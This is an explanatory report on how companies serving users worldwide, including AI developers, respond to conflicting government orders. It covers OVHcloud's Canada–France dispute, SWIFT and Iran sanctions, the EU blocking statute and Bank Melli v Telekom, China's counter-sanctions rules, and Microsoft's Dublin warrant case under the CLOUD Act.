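# How AI companies with users worldwide respond to conflicting demands from governments

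## Why one company can face contradictory orders from several governments

Companies that offer AI models over the internet usually run them from one country and serve people in most others, and some of these countries' laws conflict. One government may order a company to hand over records that another forbids it to disclose, or to cut off people whom the company has promised to serve. Cloud providers, phone makers and payment networks faced this problem before AI companies did. A company's home state is the country where it has its headquarters and whose law it can least easily avoid. A host state is any other country where it has users, staff, servers or sales. A foreign user is someone who is neither a citizen nor a resident of the home state.

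OVHcloud, a French company that rents out computing power, has faced conflicting demands from Canada and France. On 19 April 2024, the Ontario Court of Justice ordered it to give the Royal Canadian Mounted Police subscriber records and connection data for four IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. The machines were in France, Britain and Australia. France's blocking statute, a law that forbids companies to obey certain foreign laws or orders, makes it a crime to give economically sensitive information to foreign authorities outside official channels. According to heise online's *Canadian Court*, those responsible at OVHcloud risked up to six months in prison and fines of up to €90,000 per violation in France if they obeyed, and contempt proceedings in Ontario if they did not. The French economy ministry warned in two letters that direct disclosure would be illegal.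 The justice ministry offered to speed up the request if Canada sent it by the official treaty route, and OVHcloud had already preserved the data. The Canadian side insisted on direct disclosure, and in September 2025 a judge upheld the order against both the French parent and its Montreal subsidiary. On 31 July 2026, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply and with obstruction of justice. It is contesting the charges.

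The judge held that OVHcloud had a "virtual presence" in Canada, which was enough for jurisdiction, and that the French statute deserved little weight because France rarely enforces it. *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), by a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands, disputes both holdings. The idea of virtual presence comes from a 2018 British Columbia case about Craigslist, which had said beforehand that it would obey a Canadian order, whereas OVHcloud rejected Canadian jurisdiction outright. The paper also argues that a law remains binding even if prosecutors rarely use it. The first objection looks strong. The second may be right about the deference courts owe foreign law, but it poorly predicts their decisions. The judge considered the risk of a French prosecution minimal and held that Canada's national security interest outweighed deference to French law. A company's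 lawyers also have to estimate that risk and weigh it against the penalties for disobeying the Canadian order.

### Where a state gets its hold on a company

A government has the firmest hold over a company incorporated in its territory. It can fine the company, bar its directors or dissolve it, and moving a headquarters abroad is slow and expensive. A government can also arrest a company's local manager over a decision made on another continent. If the company uses servers in the country, police can seize them and courts can order whoever runs them to copy their contents. A state can also reach a company through its currency, since a payment in dollars normally passes through a bank under American law. Governments that control the export of advanced chips have a less direct but strong hold over AI companies, because large models need those chips. Any government can also refuse a company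 permission to sell in its country, by withdrawing a licence or telling local networks to block the service.

A company can escape some contradictory orders by leaving a country. An American firm that closes its Paris office and stops selling in France has little left there for a French court to seize. It cannot leave the United States in the same way, because its charter and senior staff are there. The value of a market therefore often determines how a company responds to a foreign government, but not how it responds to its home government.

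### Four kinds of demand

A government may order a company to refuse service to someone. France ordered the American network company Cloudflare to block sanctioned Russian outlets for French users of its DNS service, which translates site names into addresses. EU DisinfoLab's *Cloudflare v. Arcom* covers the legal dispute. In June 2026, the US issued a similar order on a much larger scale, barring foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

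A lawful access request is a legally backed demand for user data, or for the means to read it. The order to OVHcloud is a typical one. These requests collide because of extraterritorial law, which a state applies to conduct or data outside its borders, and every state that claims such a power adds to the number of possible conflicts. People in Europe tend to associate extraterritorial law with the US CLOUD Act, the 2018 statute under which American warrants reach data that American providers store abroad. The law firm Osler notes in *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* that Canada, Britain and the European Union all have comparable powers.

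A government may want a company to change its product. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write code that would let investigators into the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple replied that other governments would soon demand the same tool. The FBI was indirectly demanding data, since it wanted the contents of one phone, but the code would have affected the security of every similar phone.

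A government may also want a company to work for it. After the September 11 attacks, American companies, including Western Union and FedEx, voluntarily and informally helped with US intelligence collection, often after appeals to patriotism. A security partnership is a formal arrangement to supply a state's military or intelligence services, or to work with them. The Pentagon's request in early 2026 to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful military purpose concerned such a partnership.

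US surveillance law also gives US persons (US citizens, permanent residents and US organisations) more protection than anyone else. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without an individual warrant for each target. Agencies could not lawfully target US persons this way. Two customers of the same American company can therefore have quite different protection against US government surveillance, even if they use the same service on the same terms.

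### What AI companies promise, and what binds them

The documents that AI companies publish for users worldwide differ greatly in legal force. Terms of service are a contract that binds both sides, but the company drafts them, and they commonly allow it to suspend accounts and do whatever the law requires. A privacy policy describes what data the company keeps and who may see it. Regulators can punish a company that violates its policy, for deception in the United States and under data protection law in Europe. But these policies normally allow the company to disclose data in response to valid legal process, so giving chats to the police under a court order does not violate them.

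Usage policies are mostly rules that AI companies impose on their customers about what they may not do with a model. They restrict a government only if it agrees to them as a customer. According to Fried's Hudson Institute report, *Who Governs the Machine?*, the Pentagon did so in July 2025, when it took Claude onto classified networks subject to limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

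Mission statements are the broadest commitments AI companies make, and the least binding. OpenAI says its purpose is to make sure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. Fried notes that Anthropic and other leading laboratories have also presented their work as a service to humanity that transcends national boundaries. A user in Brazil cannot sue a company for failing to live up to such a statement. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against profit, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can enforce that duty.

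None of these promises overrides a valid order from the home state. The most useful ones are probably about procedure, because a company can keep them even when it has to obey. For example, it can promise to insist on a formal order and to tell the user about it where the law allows.

### Hosted models and downloadable weights

How much a government can get by pressuring an AI company depends on how the company delivers its model. A hosted model, such as Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, runs on servers that its provider controls, and users reach it over the internet. The provider can record or refuse any question or close a user's account, and a government that can give the provider orders can make it do any of these. After the June 2026 order, a French government advisory council called the suspension "the materialization of the kill switch". The technical part of that description is accurate,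 because one company turned off a service that people in other countries were using, and those users could not prevent it.

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who has them can run it. Once a developer publishes them, copies spread to machines it doesn't control. Its home government can forbid further releases but can't recall the copies already downloaded, and there is no central store of chats for police to demand. At least seven Chinese developers offer capable systems with weights that anyone can download, according to a Center for a New American Security count that Fried quotes.

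This independence is limited because the holder of the weights still needs chips to run them and gets no improvements unless the developer publishes more. Many users will also rent the chips from a cloud company, whose home state then regains some control, over the servers if not over the model.

### Three accounts of who prevails

Political scientists and lawyers developed theories of these conflicts before AI companies faced many of them. Three of these theories are useful here, and they differ most on the company's home state.

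*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that a few hubs come to carry most of a network's traffic because new members tend to join where others already are. A service with more users is worth more, and a central operator is easier to deal with. Most of these hubs are in rich countries, above all the United States. A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Unlike the power of a large market, this power can reach targets that do not trade with the state at all, as long as they depend on the hub.

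In Farrell and Newman's account, a state needs suitable domestic laws and agencies as well as jurisdiction. The United States and its allies had these for financial messaging, so they could both monitor other countries and exclude them. In internet communications, Farrell and Newman argued, Washington could oblige companies to supply information but had no institution that let it demand that they exclude other countries. The theory implies that a home state will get what it demands if the company is a hub and the state has a suitable legal instrument. For AI, export control (rules requiring government permission to send goods, software or technology to foreigners) has since provided an instrument for exclusion. The theory does not apply to goods with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure, however, and downloadable weights make AI somewhat more like such goods.

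*Digital Switzerlands* (Eichensehr, 2019) treats the companies as more independent actors. The title comes from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said in 2017 that technology companies should become a "Digital Switzerland". Eichensehr reads the phrase as claiming both that the companies are governments' equals and that they are neutral among them. Neutrality means that a company does for the US government only what it would do for any government. The motive is partly commercial. Apple made only 36.8 percent of its 2017 sales in the United States, and it would lose customers elsewhere if it were seen as an arm of the US government.

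One model describes a three-way relationship between companies, users and governments. A company resists a government's demand when it believes, and can credibly argue, that it is protecting users against that government. It complies when it sees the government and users on the same side, as when a democracy has passed a hate speech law. The model works less well when a state is not democratic, or when a local law applies abroad and sets one group of users against another. For example, Google contested a French order to remove search results worldwide because the order would have let European privacy rights determine what people elsewhere could find.

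On this account, a company should treat its home state as one government among many, and resist it when an order harms users and the company has a decent legal argument. But Eichensehr doubts that American companies will ever be perfectly neutral. Governments can compel them wherever they have assets, and they must sometimes choose between obeying and leaving a market, a choice Switzerland never faces. A company hardly has that choice with its home state, because leaving is not realistic.

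The third account, Alan Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries*, is narrower and looks at companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook that stand between investigators and the data they want. These companies have financial and ideological reasons to resist, and they do so by insisting on procedure and going to court. A government that could once ask quietly must now obtain an order, which brings in judges and other officials who may object. According to *Developments in the Law* (2018), a Harvard Law Review survey, these companies decide how easy or difficult access will be. The account therefore predicts that a home state will get much of what it demands, but not all of it, and only after a delay. Google's figures for the second half of 2016 fit this reasonably well, since the company produced some data for about 65 percent of requests.

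The three accounts differ on how a company would respond to an order to stop serving foreigners. Farrell and Newman would expect it to obey. Eichensehr's model calls for it to fight the order if it has a viable case. Rozenshtein wrote about surveillance, and his mechanism applies only partly here. A company that delays handing over a file still has the file, but one that delays cutting off users is already in breach. Much of the disagreement is about different stages of the same dispute, since a company can litigate hard and still lose.

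### The responses open to a company

A company that receives an unwelcome order has seven broad options, which it can combine.

- It can comply narrowly. A Paris court told Cloudflare to block pirate sports streams "by any effective means". Cloudflare did so through its content delivery network, which stores and serves copies of websites, and left its DNS service alone. As Van der Sar, in *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties in France*, reported, the court accepted this and rejected the broadcaster Canal+'s request for penalties of €50,000 per site per day.
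- Over-compliance means obeying an order more broadly than it requires, because the narrow version is impractical or risky. Anthropic could not tell its customers' nationalities apart in June 2026, so it switched the two models off for everyone.
- It can litigate, as OVHcloud is doing. The CLOUD Act leaves room for this: a provider can still ask an American court to weigh the conflict with foreign law, in what lawyers call a comity challenge, as Osler explains.
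- It can negotiate over scope or timing. OpenAI accepted a staggered release of GPT-5.6, with approved partners first, while federal agencies tested the model.
- It can redesign the product so that it cannot comply. The CLOUD Act does not oblige providers to decrypt data, so a cloud company may let customers hold the only keys. This suits stored files better than AI chats, because a hosted model ordinarily has to process the question in readable form.
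- It can enlist another government. OVHcloud had letters from two French ministries, which documented the conflict thoroughly and did not persuade the judge.
- It can leave. Quad9, a nonprofit that runs a free DNS service, announced that it would stop serving France on 24 November 2026 after a court ordered it to block sites accused of copyright infringement, according to Mullin (2026), in *French Court’s Site-Blocking Orders Drive Quad9 Out Of France*.

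Quad9 and Cloudflare faced similar French orders, with opposite results. The most likely reason is that Cloudflare could satisfy the court through a second product, while Quad9 had only its DNS service.

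## SWIFT, Iran and European laws against obeying US sanctions

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries payment messages between banks. It holds no deposits and moves no money. When a bank in Milan pays a supplier in Seoul, it sends a coded instruction over SWIFT's network, and the banks at each end then adjust the accounts they hold with one another. More than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries use the network. A bank that loses access can send instructions by other means, but few foreign banks will accept them.

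SWIFT, a cooperative of its member banks, has its headquarters outside Brussels, so Belgium is its home state and EU law applies to it. But the United States could still put strong pressure on it. SWIFT kept copies of its messages at two data centres, in the Netherlands and Virginia, so that either could take over if the other failed. American bankers sat on its board. Almost all its members also needed dollars, so they had reason to fear a dispute between SWIFT and the US Treasury.

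### Secret subpoenas for payment records

In October 2001, the Treasury began sending SWIFT's American operation administrative subpoenas, which are demands for records that an agency can issue without a judge. The subpoenas covered messages in bulk because SWIFT had no practical way to search its traffic for a suspect's name. SWIFT handed over the messages and told the central banks that oversee it, but not its customers or Europe's data protection authorities. After bargaining with SWIFT, the Treasury agreed to search the data only in terrorism investigations, to have an outside firm audit the searches, and to let SWIFT's staff watch the analysts and stop a search.

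The New York Times exposed the programme in June 2006. It reported that SWIFT's executives had wanted to withdraw in 2003 and that senior officials, including Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan, had persuaded them to stay. In September 2006, Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had violated Belgian data protection law. The commission imposed no fine and closed the case in 2008, and SWIFT supplied data throughout.

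A change to SWIFT's network had more effect than the Belgian finding. From 2010 SWIFT stored messages between European banks only in the Netherlands and Switzerland, where a subpoena served in Virginia could not easily reach them, so the US government now needed European consent. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and approved a revised one in July, which took effect on 1 August. It requires Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each request before SWIFT complies, and lets an EU official in Washington stop individual searches. In practice the checks were weaker than this suggests. Europol's data protection supervisors found in 2011 that the agency had approved requests too vague to verify. The bulk transfers continued under the treaty. This is close to what Rozenshtein's account of surveillance intermediaries would predict, although he wrote about American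 companies.

### Cutting off Iranian banks in 2012 and 2018

SWIFT has disconnected Iranian banks twice, but EU law required it to do so only the first time, in 2012. In February of that year, a US Senate committee approved a bill that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT and its directors if they kept serving Iranian banks that the US had blacklisted. SWIFT waited for an instruction from Europe. On 15 March the EU prohibited companies from supplying financial messaging to Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions, and SWIFT disconnected those banks two days later. It reconnected most of them in early 2016, after the nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers lifted many sanctions.

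President Trump withdrew from that deal in May 2018, and US sanctions on Iran's banks returned in full on 5 November. The EU still supported the deal and had made it illegal for European companies to comply with the renewed sanctions. Shortly before the deadline, US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin warned that SWIFT could face sanctions. On 5 November SWIFT announced that it was suspending some Iranian banks. It called the step regrettable and cited the stability and integrity of the global financial system, without mentioning US sanctions.

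That wording was probably deliberate, because European law made SWIFT's motive decisive. SWIFT broke the law if it acted to satisfy the US government, but arguably not if it acted out of concern for the financial system. No European authority penalised it. Farrell and Newman's theory that a state with authority over a hub can shut others out explains the result, but the state that prevailed was the United States, which was only a host state and not SWIFT's home state. SWIFT's members could not do without the US dollar.

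### What the EU blocking statute forbids

SWIFT may have broken Council Regulation 2271/96, usually called the blocking statute, which the EU adopted in 1996 against American secondary sanctions. Primary sanctions bind Americans and people in the United States, while secondary sanctions are aimed at foreigners who deal with the target from elsewhere. Schmidt (2026) explains in *Hintergrund, aktuelle Rechtsprechung und aktuelle rechtspolitische Entwicklungen im Bereich der Sanktionsabwehr* that a foreigner who ignores secondary sanctions risks fines, exclusion from American public contracts and financial markets, and being added to the American blacklist, the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. The EU was originally responding to a 1996 American law on Cuba, which Washington soon agreed not to apply to Europeans. European authorities hardly used the statute for two decades.

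The statute covers companies incorporated in the EU and most people who live or work there. An annex lists the foreign laws it targets, all of them American. Those covered may not comply with a listed law, directly or through a subsidiary, "actively or by deliberate omission". European courts may not recognise foreign judgments that give effect to a listed law. A European company that suffers losses because of such a law can sue whoever caused them. A company must also tell the European Commission within 30 days if a listed law affects its interests.

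In response to Trump's withdrawal, the European Commission (2018) replaced the annex with one that included the revived Iran sanctions, effective 7 August 2018. Each change to the annex requires an EU decision, and in 2025 members of the European Parliament were still asking the Commission to add US sanctions on the International Criminal Court.

A company that wants to comply with US sanctions may ask the European Commission for permission. It must show that refusing to comply would seriously damage its own interests or the EU's. The Commission then consults a committee of member states. The Commission's criteria include whether the company has a parent or subsidiary in the United States, whether American authorities are already investigating it, and whether the losses could bankrupt it. By late 2018 the Council of the European Union knew of only five requests, although the law covers every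 company in the EU. Applying also puts on record that the company wants to comply because of the sanctions, a motive it could otherwise keep private.

Each member state sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportional and dissuasive". In Germany the maximum fine is €500,000.

The statute's main weakness is that it prohibits leaving Iran only for certain reasons. In guidance quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission told European companies that they were "free to choose" whether to start, continue or cease business in Iran. A company may leave because Iran is unprofitable, but not because the US Treasury demands it. The Commission had acknowledged in 2015 that it can be difficult to establish why a company turned business down. AI companies can give similar commercial reasons for leaving countries off the lists of places they serve.

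### Bank Melli against Telekom Deutschland

A dispute over telephone lines in Germany eventually tested how far a court could look into a company's motive. Bank Melli Iran, which is owned by the Iranian state, bought its phone and internet services in Germany from Telekom Deutschland, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom. The bank always paid on time and needed the lines to do business from its German offices. European Business Review puts the contract's value at just over €2,000 a month.

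On 16 November 2018, eleven days after the US sanctions returned, Telekom cancelled all its contracts with the bank and with at least four other blacklisted companies in Germany with links to Iran, effective immediately. The legal scholar Markus Lieberknecht points out that Deutsche Telekom was then pursuing a multibillion-dollar merger between its American subsidiary and Sprint, and had good reason not to anger American officials over a minor customer. A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep providing service to the bank for the normal notice period. In December, Telekom gave ordinary notice without offering reasons. The same court later accepted this termination, and the bank appealed.

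The appeal court asked the EU's highest court four questions. The first two were whether the statute applied when no American authority had ordered Telekom to do anything, and whether Telekom had to prove that it had an innocent motive. The appeal court also asked whether a cancellation that broke the statute had to be void or whether a fine would be enough, and whether Telekom would have to keep the customer even if that put half of its group's turnover at risk.

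In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the statute applies even if no American authority has ordered a company to comply with the US laws it lists. The court reasoned that those laws work through the threat of punishment, so a ban limited to direct orders would not prevent most of their effect.

The court took a middle position on the burden of proof. A company may end a contract with a blacklisted customer without giving reasons. German law would normally require the customer to prove a forbidden motive, but the customer can rarely get the evidence, which is in the company's own files. The court therefore ruled that if the available evidence suggests at first sight that the company was complying with US sanctions, the company must prove that it was not. This would have been hard for Telekom, which had dropped at least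 five blacklisted customers at once, within two weeks of the sanctions' return.

The court also held that German judges could declare the cancellation void, as long as the effect on Telekom was not disproportionate. The judges had to weigh the statute's aims against how likely and how large Telekom's losses would be if it kept the customer. Telekom had never asked the Commission for permission to comply with the US sanctions, which counted against it.

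The ruling on proof made the statute considerably easier to enforce. Under the proportionality test, however, a company with more business in the United States can point to larger losses and so has a better case for being exempted. The statute may therefore give less protection to Iranian customers whose suppliers are more vulnerable to US pressure. Telekom apparently lost despite the test when the Hamburg appeal court ruled in October 2022, judging by a report in the Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune.

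### Half a million euros against half of turnover

Telekom's decision in November 2018 made commercial sense even if it was illegal. According to the judgment, breaching the statute could bring a fine of up to €500,000, while Deutsche Telekom's group earned about half of its turnover in the United States. The group reported revenue of about €76 billion for 2018 in its annual report, so half would be about €38 billion, or 76,000 times the maximum fine.

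A company compares expected losses, which depend on the probability of each penalty as well as its size. Let *p* be the chance that Washington punishes the company for keeping the customer and *L* the resulting loss. Let *q* be the chance of a German fine for dropping the customer and *F* the amount. Obeying Washington is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than *q* × *F*.

Assumptions that favour the German side hardly change the result. Suppose Telekom was certain to be fined the maximum for each of the five customers it dropped, or €2.5 million in all. Suppose also that American punishment would have cost it only one year's profit on its US business, or €1.9 billion at a margin of 5 percent. Obeying Washington would still have been cheaper if the chance of American punishment was above about 1 in 760. The company could not rule out a risk that small. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas had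 agreed to pay the American authorities almost $9 billion for violating US sanctions.

Raising the fine would help only if the increase were enormous. A fine of 4 percent of worldwide turnover, the maximum under EU data protection law, would have been about €3 billion for Telekom, but a company that feared exclusion from the American market might still have paid it. A court order to keep the lines open works differently, because disobeying it brings further penalties and a company that obeys can show the order to American officials as evidence that it had no choice.

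SWIFT and Telekom both had European home states, and both yielded to the United States as a host state. An American AI company is in a simpler position because its home government is also the one that can do the most damage to its business. A European blocking law would have to outweigh both that government's authority over the company and the damage it could do.

### Fruehauf and the Siberian pipeline

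European governments had resisted American sanctions more successfully decades earlier, when they took direct control of what a local company did. The Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned most of the French trailer maker Fruehauf-France, which agreed in late 1964 to supply trailers to the French truck maker Berliet for export to China. The US Treasury ordered the American parent to stop the sale, because American law then banned almost all trade with China. Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France from the contract, so Fruehauf-France faced a large claim for damages.

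The company's French directors went to court against the American majority. In February 1965, a French commercial court appointed a temporary administrator to run the company and deliver the trailers, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld this in May. The judges noted that cancelling would have endangered more than 600 jobs. The US Treasury dropped the matter on the ground that the Detroit parent no longer controlled its subsidiary. Fruehauf-France delivered the trailers, and the parent was not punished.

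A larger dispute arose in 1982 over a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Europe. Western European companies had contracts to supply equipment for it, but in June President Reagan extended American export restrictions to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. In August the French government requisitioned the services of Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, and compressors left for the Soviet Union within days. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies, including the turbine maker John Brown, to obey the American rules. In September a Dutch court ordered Sensor Nederland, another American subsidiary, to deliver its equipment. The United States retaliated by cutting off Dresser France and others from American goods and technology. Reagan lifted the restrictions in November 1982, after talks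 with the allies about a common policy on trade with the Soviet Union.

These governments succeeded where the blocking statute mostly failed, probably in large part because they ordered companies by name to deliver particular goods. A French or Dutch subsidiary that received such an order could not invent a commercial reason for refusing, and its parent could truthfully tell the US government that a foreign authority had overruled it. The blocking statute leaves each company to decide, usually in private, whether to risk its American business. The company's banks and insurers face the same decision, and a sale can fail if any one of them refuses.

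Politics also mattered. In 1982 Reagan was in open conflict with his main allies and wanted a settlement. In 2018 European governments objected to the American sanctions, but none of them ordered SWIFT to reconnect the Iranian banks. The older cases also concerned finished or nearly finished machines in European factories. If a French court appointed an administrator to run an American AI company's Paris office, the administrator would find sales staff and contracts, but probably not the model weights.

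### China's blocking orders

The EU reimposed many of its own sanctions on Iran in September 2025, including asset freezes on major Iranian banks, so European companies now face this conflict less often. Chinese companies are more exposed to it. China buys 90 percent of Iran's oil, according to China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against Washington’s Iran sanctions* (2026), and the United States has blacklisted several of the refineries that process it.

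Under blocking rules issued in January 2021, China's Commerce Ministry can forbid anyone in China to comply with a particular foreign measure. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 authorises countermeasures against those who help carry out foreign sanctions, and lets Chinese companies sue them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes two regulations from April 2026, one against foreign claims of extraterritorial jurisdiction and one restricting the collection of information about Chinese supply chains. The law firm Reed Smith notes that penalties under the jurisdiction regulation include fines, travel bans and limits on cross-border data transfers.

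The ministry issued its first blocking order on 2 May 2026, against US sanctions on five refineries, including a large private one owned by Hengli Petrochemical. The order also binds foreigners in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) warns that these subsidiaries must comply whatever their parents' global policies require. The ministry can grant exemptions. It can also issue warnings and fines, though the rules don't specify amounts.

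Within days, China's financial regulator advised the country's largest banks to suspend new loans to the same five refineries, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026). The regulator gave this guidance verbally and told the banks not to call in existing loans, according to The Standard's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US sanctioned refiners* (2026), which noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. If the report is accurate, Beijing publicly forbade its banks to obey the sanctions while privately limiting their exposure to the refineries. The financial calculation behind the outcome of Telekom's case would explain this. Large banks need access to dollars, whereas private refiners typically depend less on American finance, according to Fortune (2026), and can settle some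 transactions in yuan. Traders expected the refineries to keep operating, according to S&P Global.

China's threats may restrain Washington more than they change what companies do. When the United States announced new secondary sanctions over Iran in August 2026, it targeted companies in Hong Kong and mainland China but left out the large Chinese banks. Beijing warned that it would retaliate against any significant expansion of the sanctions. The warning's effect is hard to judge because the American government also had other reasons not to disrupt banks that handle so much world trade.

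China has also applied its rules beyond sanctions. On 15 May 2026, the Justice Ministry prohibited cooperation with an EU investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The Commission had reportedly demanded extensive records from Chinese banks. China took about a month to use the April regulation, after taking five years to issue an order under its 2021 rules. In August the Commerce Ministry banned people and organisations in China from dealing with six American entities that it accused of supporting US sanctions over Xinjiang. They include the Responsible Business Alliance, whose audits many multinationals use to check their Chinese suppliers, according to Morrison Foerster's *MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on China’s Countermeasure List* (2026). The ministry responded more mildly to US sanctions on two Chinese companies over Cuba in November.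 It protested and reserved the right to act, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct wrongful practices over sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026).

Private lawsuits could cost foreign companies more than the ministry's fines. In February and March 2026, Haiyue Energy, a Chinese state-controlled company that is not under sanctions, sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks. The banks had blocked about $40 million that Haiyue was sending to a Hong Kong oil trader, which the US Treasury later blacklisted. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai have accepted the cases but not yet decided them. Haiyue's claim is dozens of times larger than Germany's maximum fine, and the defendants have assets in China from which a court could collect. In May the Chinese semiconductor company Wingtech sued its Dutch subsidiary Nexperia for about $1.2 billion over restrictions that the Dutch authorities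 had imposed.

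## Microsoft between US law and its customers abroad

Microsoft, which is based near Seattle, sells e-mail, office software and cloud computing in most countries. Its home government is the United States, whose sanctions SWIFT and Telekom obeyed from Europe. Since 2013 it has faced American demands for foreign customers' data, sanctions against some of those customers, and evidence that a foreign army was using its servers for mass surveillance. It has also written some of its promises to European customers into contracts, so its conduct can be checked against fairly exact wording.

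### The warrant for e-mail in Dublin

In December 2013, a federal magistrate judge in New York signed a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft e-mail account in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States. The messages were on a server in Dublin, because Microsoft stored mail according to the country users named when they signed up, which it did not check. Microsoft refused to retrieve the messages and asked the court to cancel that part of the warrant.

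Both sides accepted that an employee could copy the messages from the United States, but they disagreed about where the search would take place. The prosecutors argued that a warrant under the Stored Communications Act of 1986 works like a subpoena, which obliges a company to produce anything it controls, wherever it is kept. Microsoft argued that copying a customer's messages stored in Ireland was a search in Ireland, which Congress had never authorised. It said the prosecutors should ask the Irish authorities for help under a treaty, and Ireland told the court that it would consider such a request. Two judges in New York sided with the prosecutors. Microsoft then accepted a finding of contempt of court so that it could appeal.

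On 14 July 2016, three appeal judges ruled unanimously for Microsoft. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress says otherwise, and the 1986 Act does not mention data abroad. The judges decided that the Act mainly protects users' privacy, and that the government's invasion of that privacy would take place in Dublin, where Microsoft would have to seize the messages. One of the judges, Gerard Lynch, urged Congress to revise the law, which he considered badly outdated.

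Under the ruling, an American in New York could put his mail beyond the reach of a US warrant by telling Microsoft that he lived in Ireland. The ruling also suited Microsoft better than Google, which moved pieces of files between countries automatically and could not always say where a message was. In February 2017 a magistrate judge in Philadelphia, whom the New York ruling did not bind, ordered Google to hand over data stored abroad.

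The Supreme Court heard the Dublin case in February 2018. Before it ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act on 23 March as part of a spending bill, with Microsoft's support. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant a week later, and the court dismissed the case in April because nothing remained to decide. Microsoft had kept the messages from the prosecutors for more than four years, much as Rozenshtein's account of surveillance intermediaries would predict. Its court victory lasted less than two years, because a company's home government can change a statute after losing a case over what it means.

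### How the CLOUD Act works

The CLOUD Act covers all data in the "possession, custody, or control" of a provider within US jurisdiction, including data stored abroad. To get the contents of messages, investigators still need a judge's warrant, which requires probable cause that the messages contain evidence of a crime. These warrants are available for ordinary crimes as well as serious ones. The Act requires a serious crime only when a foreign government uses it to get data from American companies. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, telling a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that the crime must be serious, which overstates the protection.

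A provider has 14 days to ask a judge to cancel or narrow a demand. It must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor living in the United States, and that disclosure would risk violating the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The judge then weighs the interests of both governments, the penalties the provider might face abroad, the customer's ties to each country, and whether investigators could get the evidence another way.

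A government qualifies only if it has an agreement with the United States under the Act and gives providers a similar right to object. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. In other cases, a provider has only the older comity challenge. In April 2025, Microsoft (2025) wrote that the 2018 Act "guarantees our right to object" to American demands that conflict with EU law. This overstated the right, because the EU had no agreement at the time and Microsoft could not have used the Act's own procedure to resist a demand for the Dublin messages.

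The agreements also help foreign police. American law normally forbids US providers from giving the contents of messages to other governments, which must instead send a treaty request and often wait months. An agreement lifts that ban, so British police can send an order straight to Microsoft, as long as the order does not target US persons or anyone in the United States. The US Justice Department told Congress in 2024 that Britain had made more than 20,000 such requests in two years, while the United States had made 63. Britain makes more requests because the large providers are American.

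### Secret directives under Section 702

The CLOUD Act concerns criminal investigations, whereas intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages under Section 702. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence tell a court that sits in secret which kinds of foreign intelligence they want, such as information on terrorism. The court reviews these categories and the rules for choosing targets and handling the results, but not the targets' names.

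Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) then pick e-mail addresses and other identifiers that belong to foreigners outside the United States. They must expect the person to have or receive foreign intelligence information, but the person need not be a suspect or know anything secret. The government sends the provider a directive requiring it to turn over the messages and keep the matter secret. Agencies targeted about 290,000 foreigners this way in 2024.

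A provider may challenge a directive in the secret court. Yahoo challenged one under a predecessor law and lost in 2008, after the government had asked for fines of $250,000 a day. According to documents that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, Microsoft was the first company included in PRISM, the agency's programme for collecting data from internet companies, in 2007. The agencies can also intercept foreigners' communications abroad under a presidential order, Executive Order 12333 (Irion, 2026, *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*).

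Outsiders can hardly check what companies say about these directives. Google's representative told the French inquiry that the law lets his company publish only wide ranges, such as 0 to 500, and that its French staff knew nothing more exact. De Bilbao said under oath that Microsoft had never disclosed data from European public administrations. She also said it had committed to contesting demands under both the CLOUD Act and Section 702. Her denial is credible for criminal warrants, which Microsoft says it passes on to the customer. It is much weaker evidence about Section 702, because managers in Paris may never learn of a directive that Microsoft receives in the United States.

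### Two data deals struck down and a third in force

EU law allows companies to send personal data to another country only if the data will have protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU. The European Commission has approved three successive arrangements for the United States. After Snowden's disclosures, the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained about Facebook's transfers, and his complaint led the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the first arrangement, Safe Harbour, in October 2015. The court held that a law giving authorities general access to the contents of communications violates the core of the right to privacy. It also objected that Europeans had no legal remedy.

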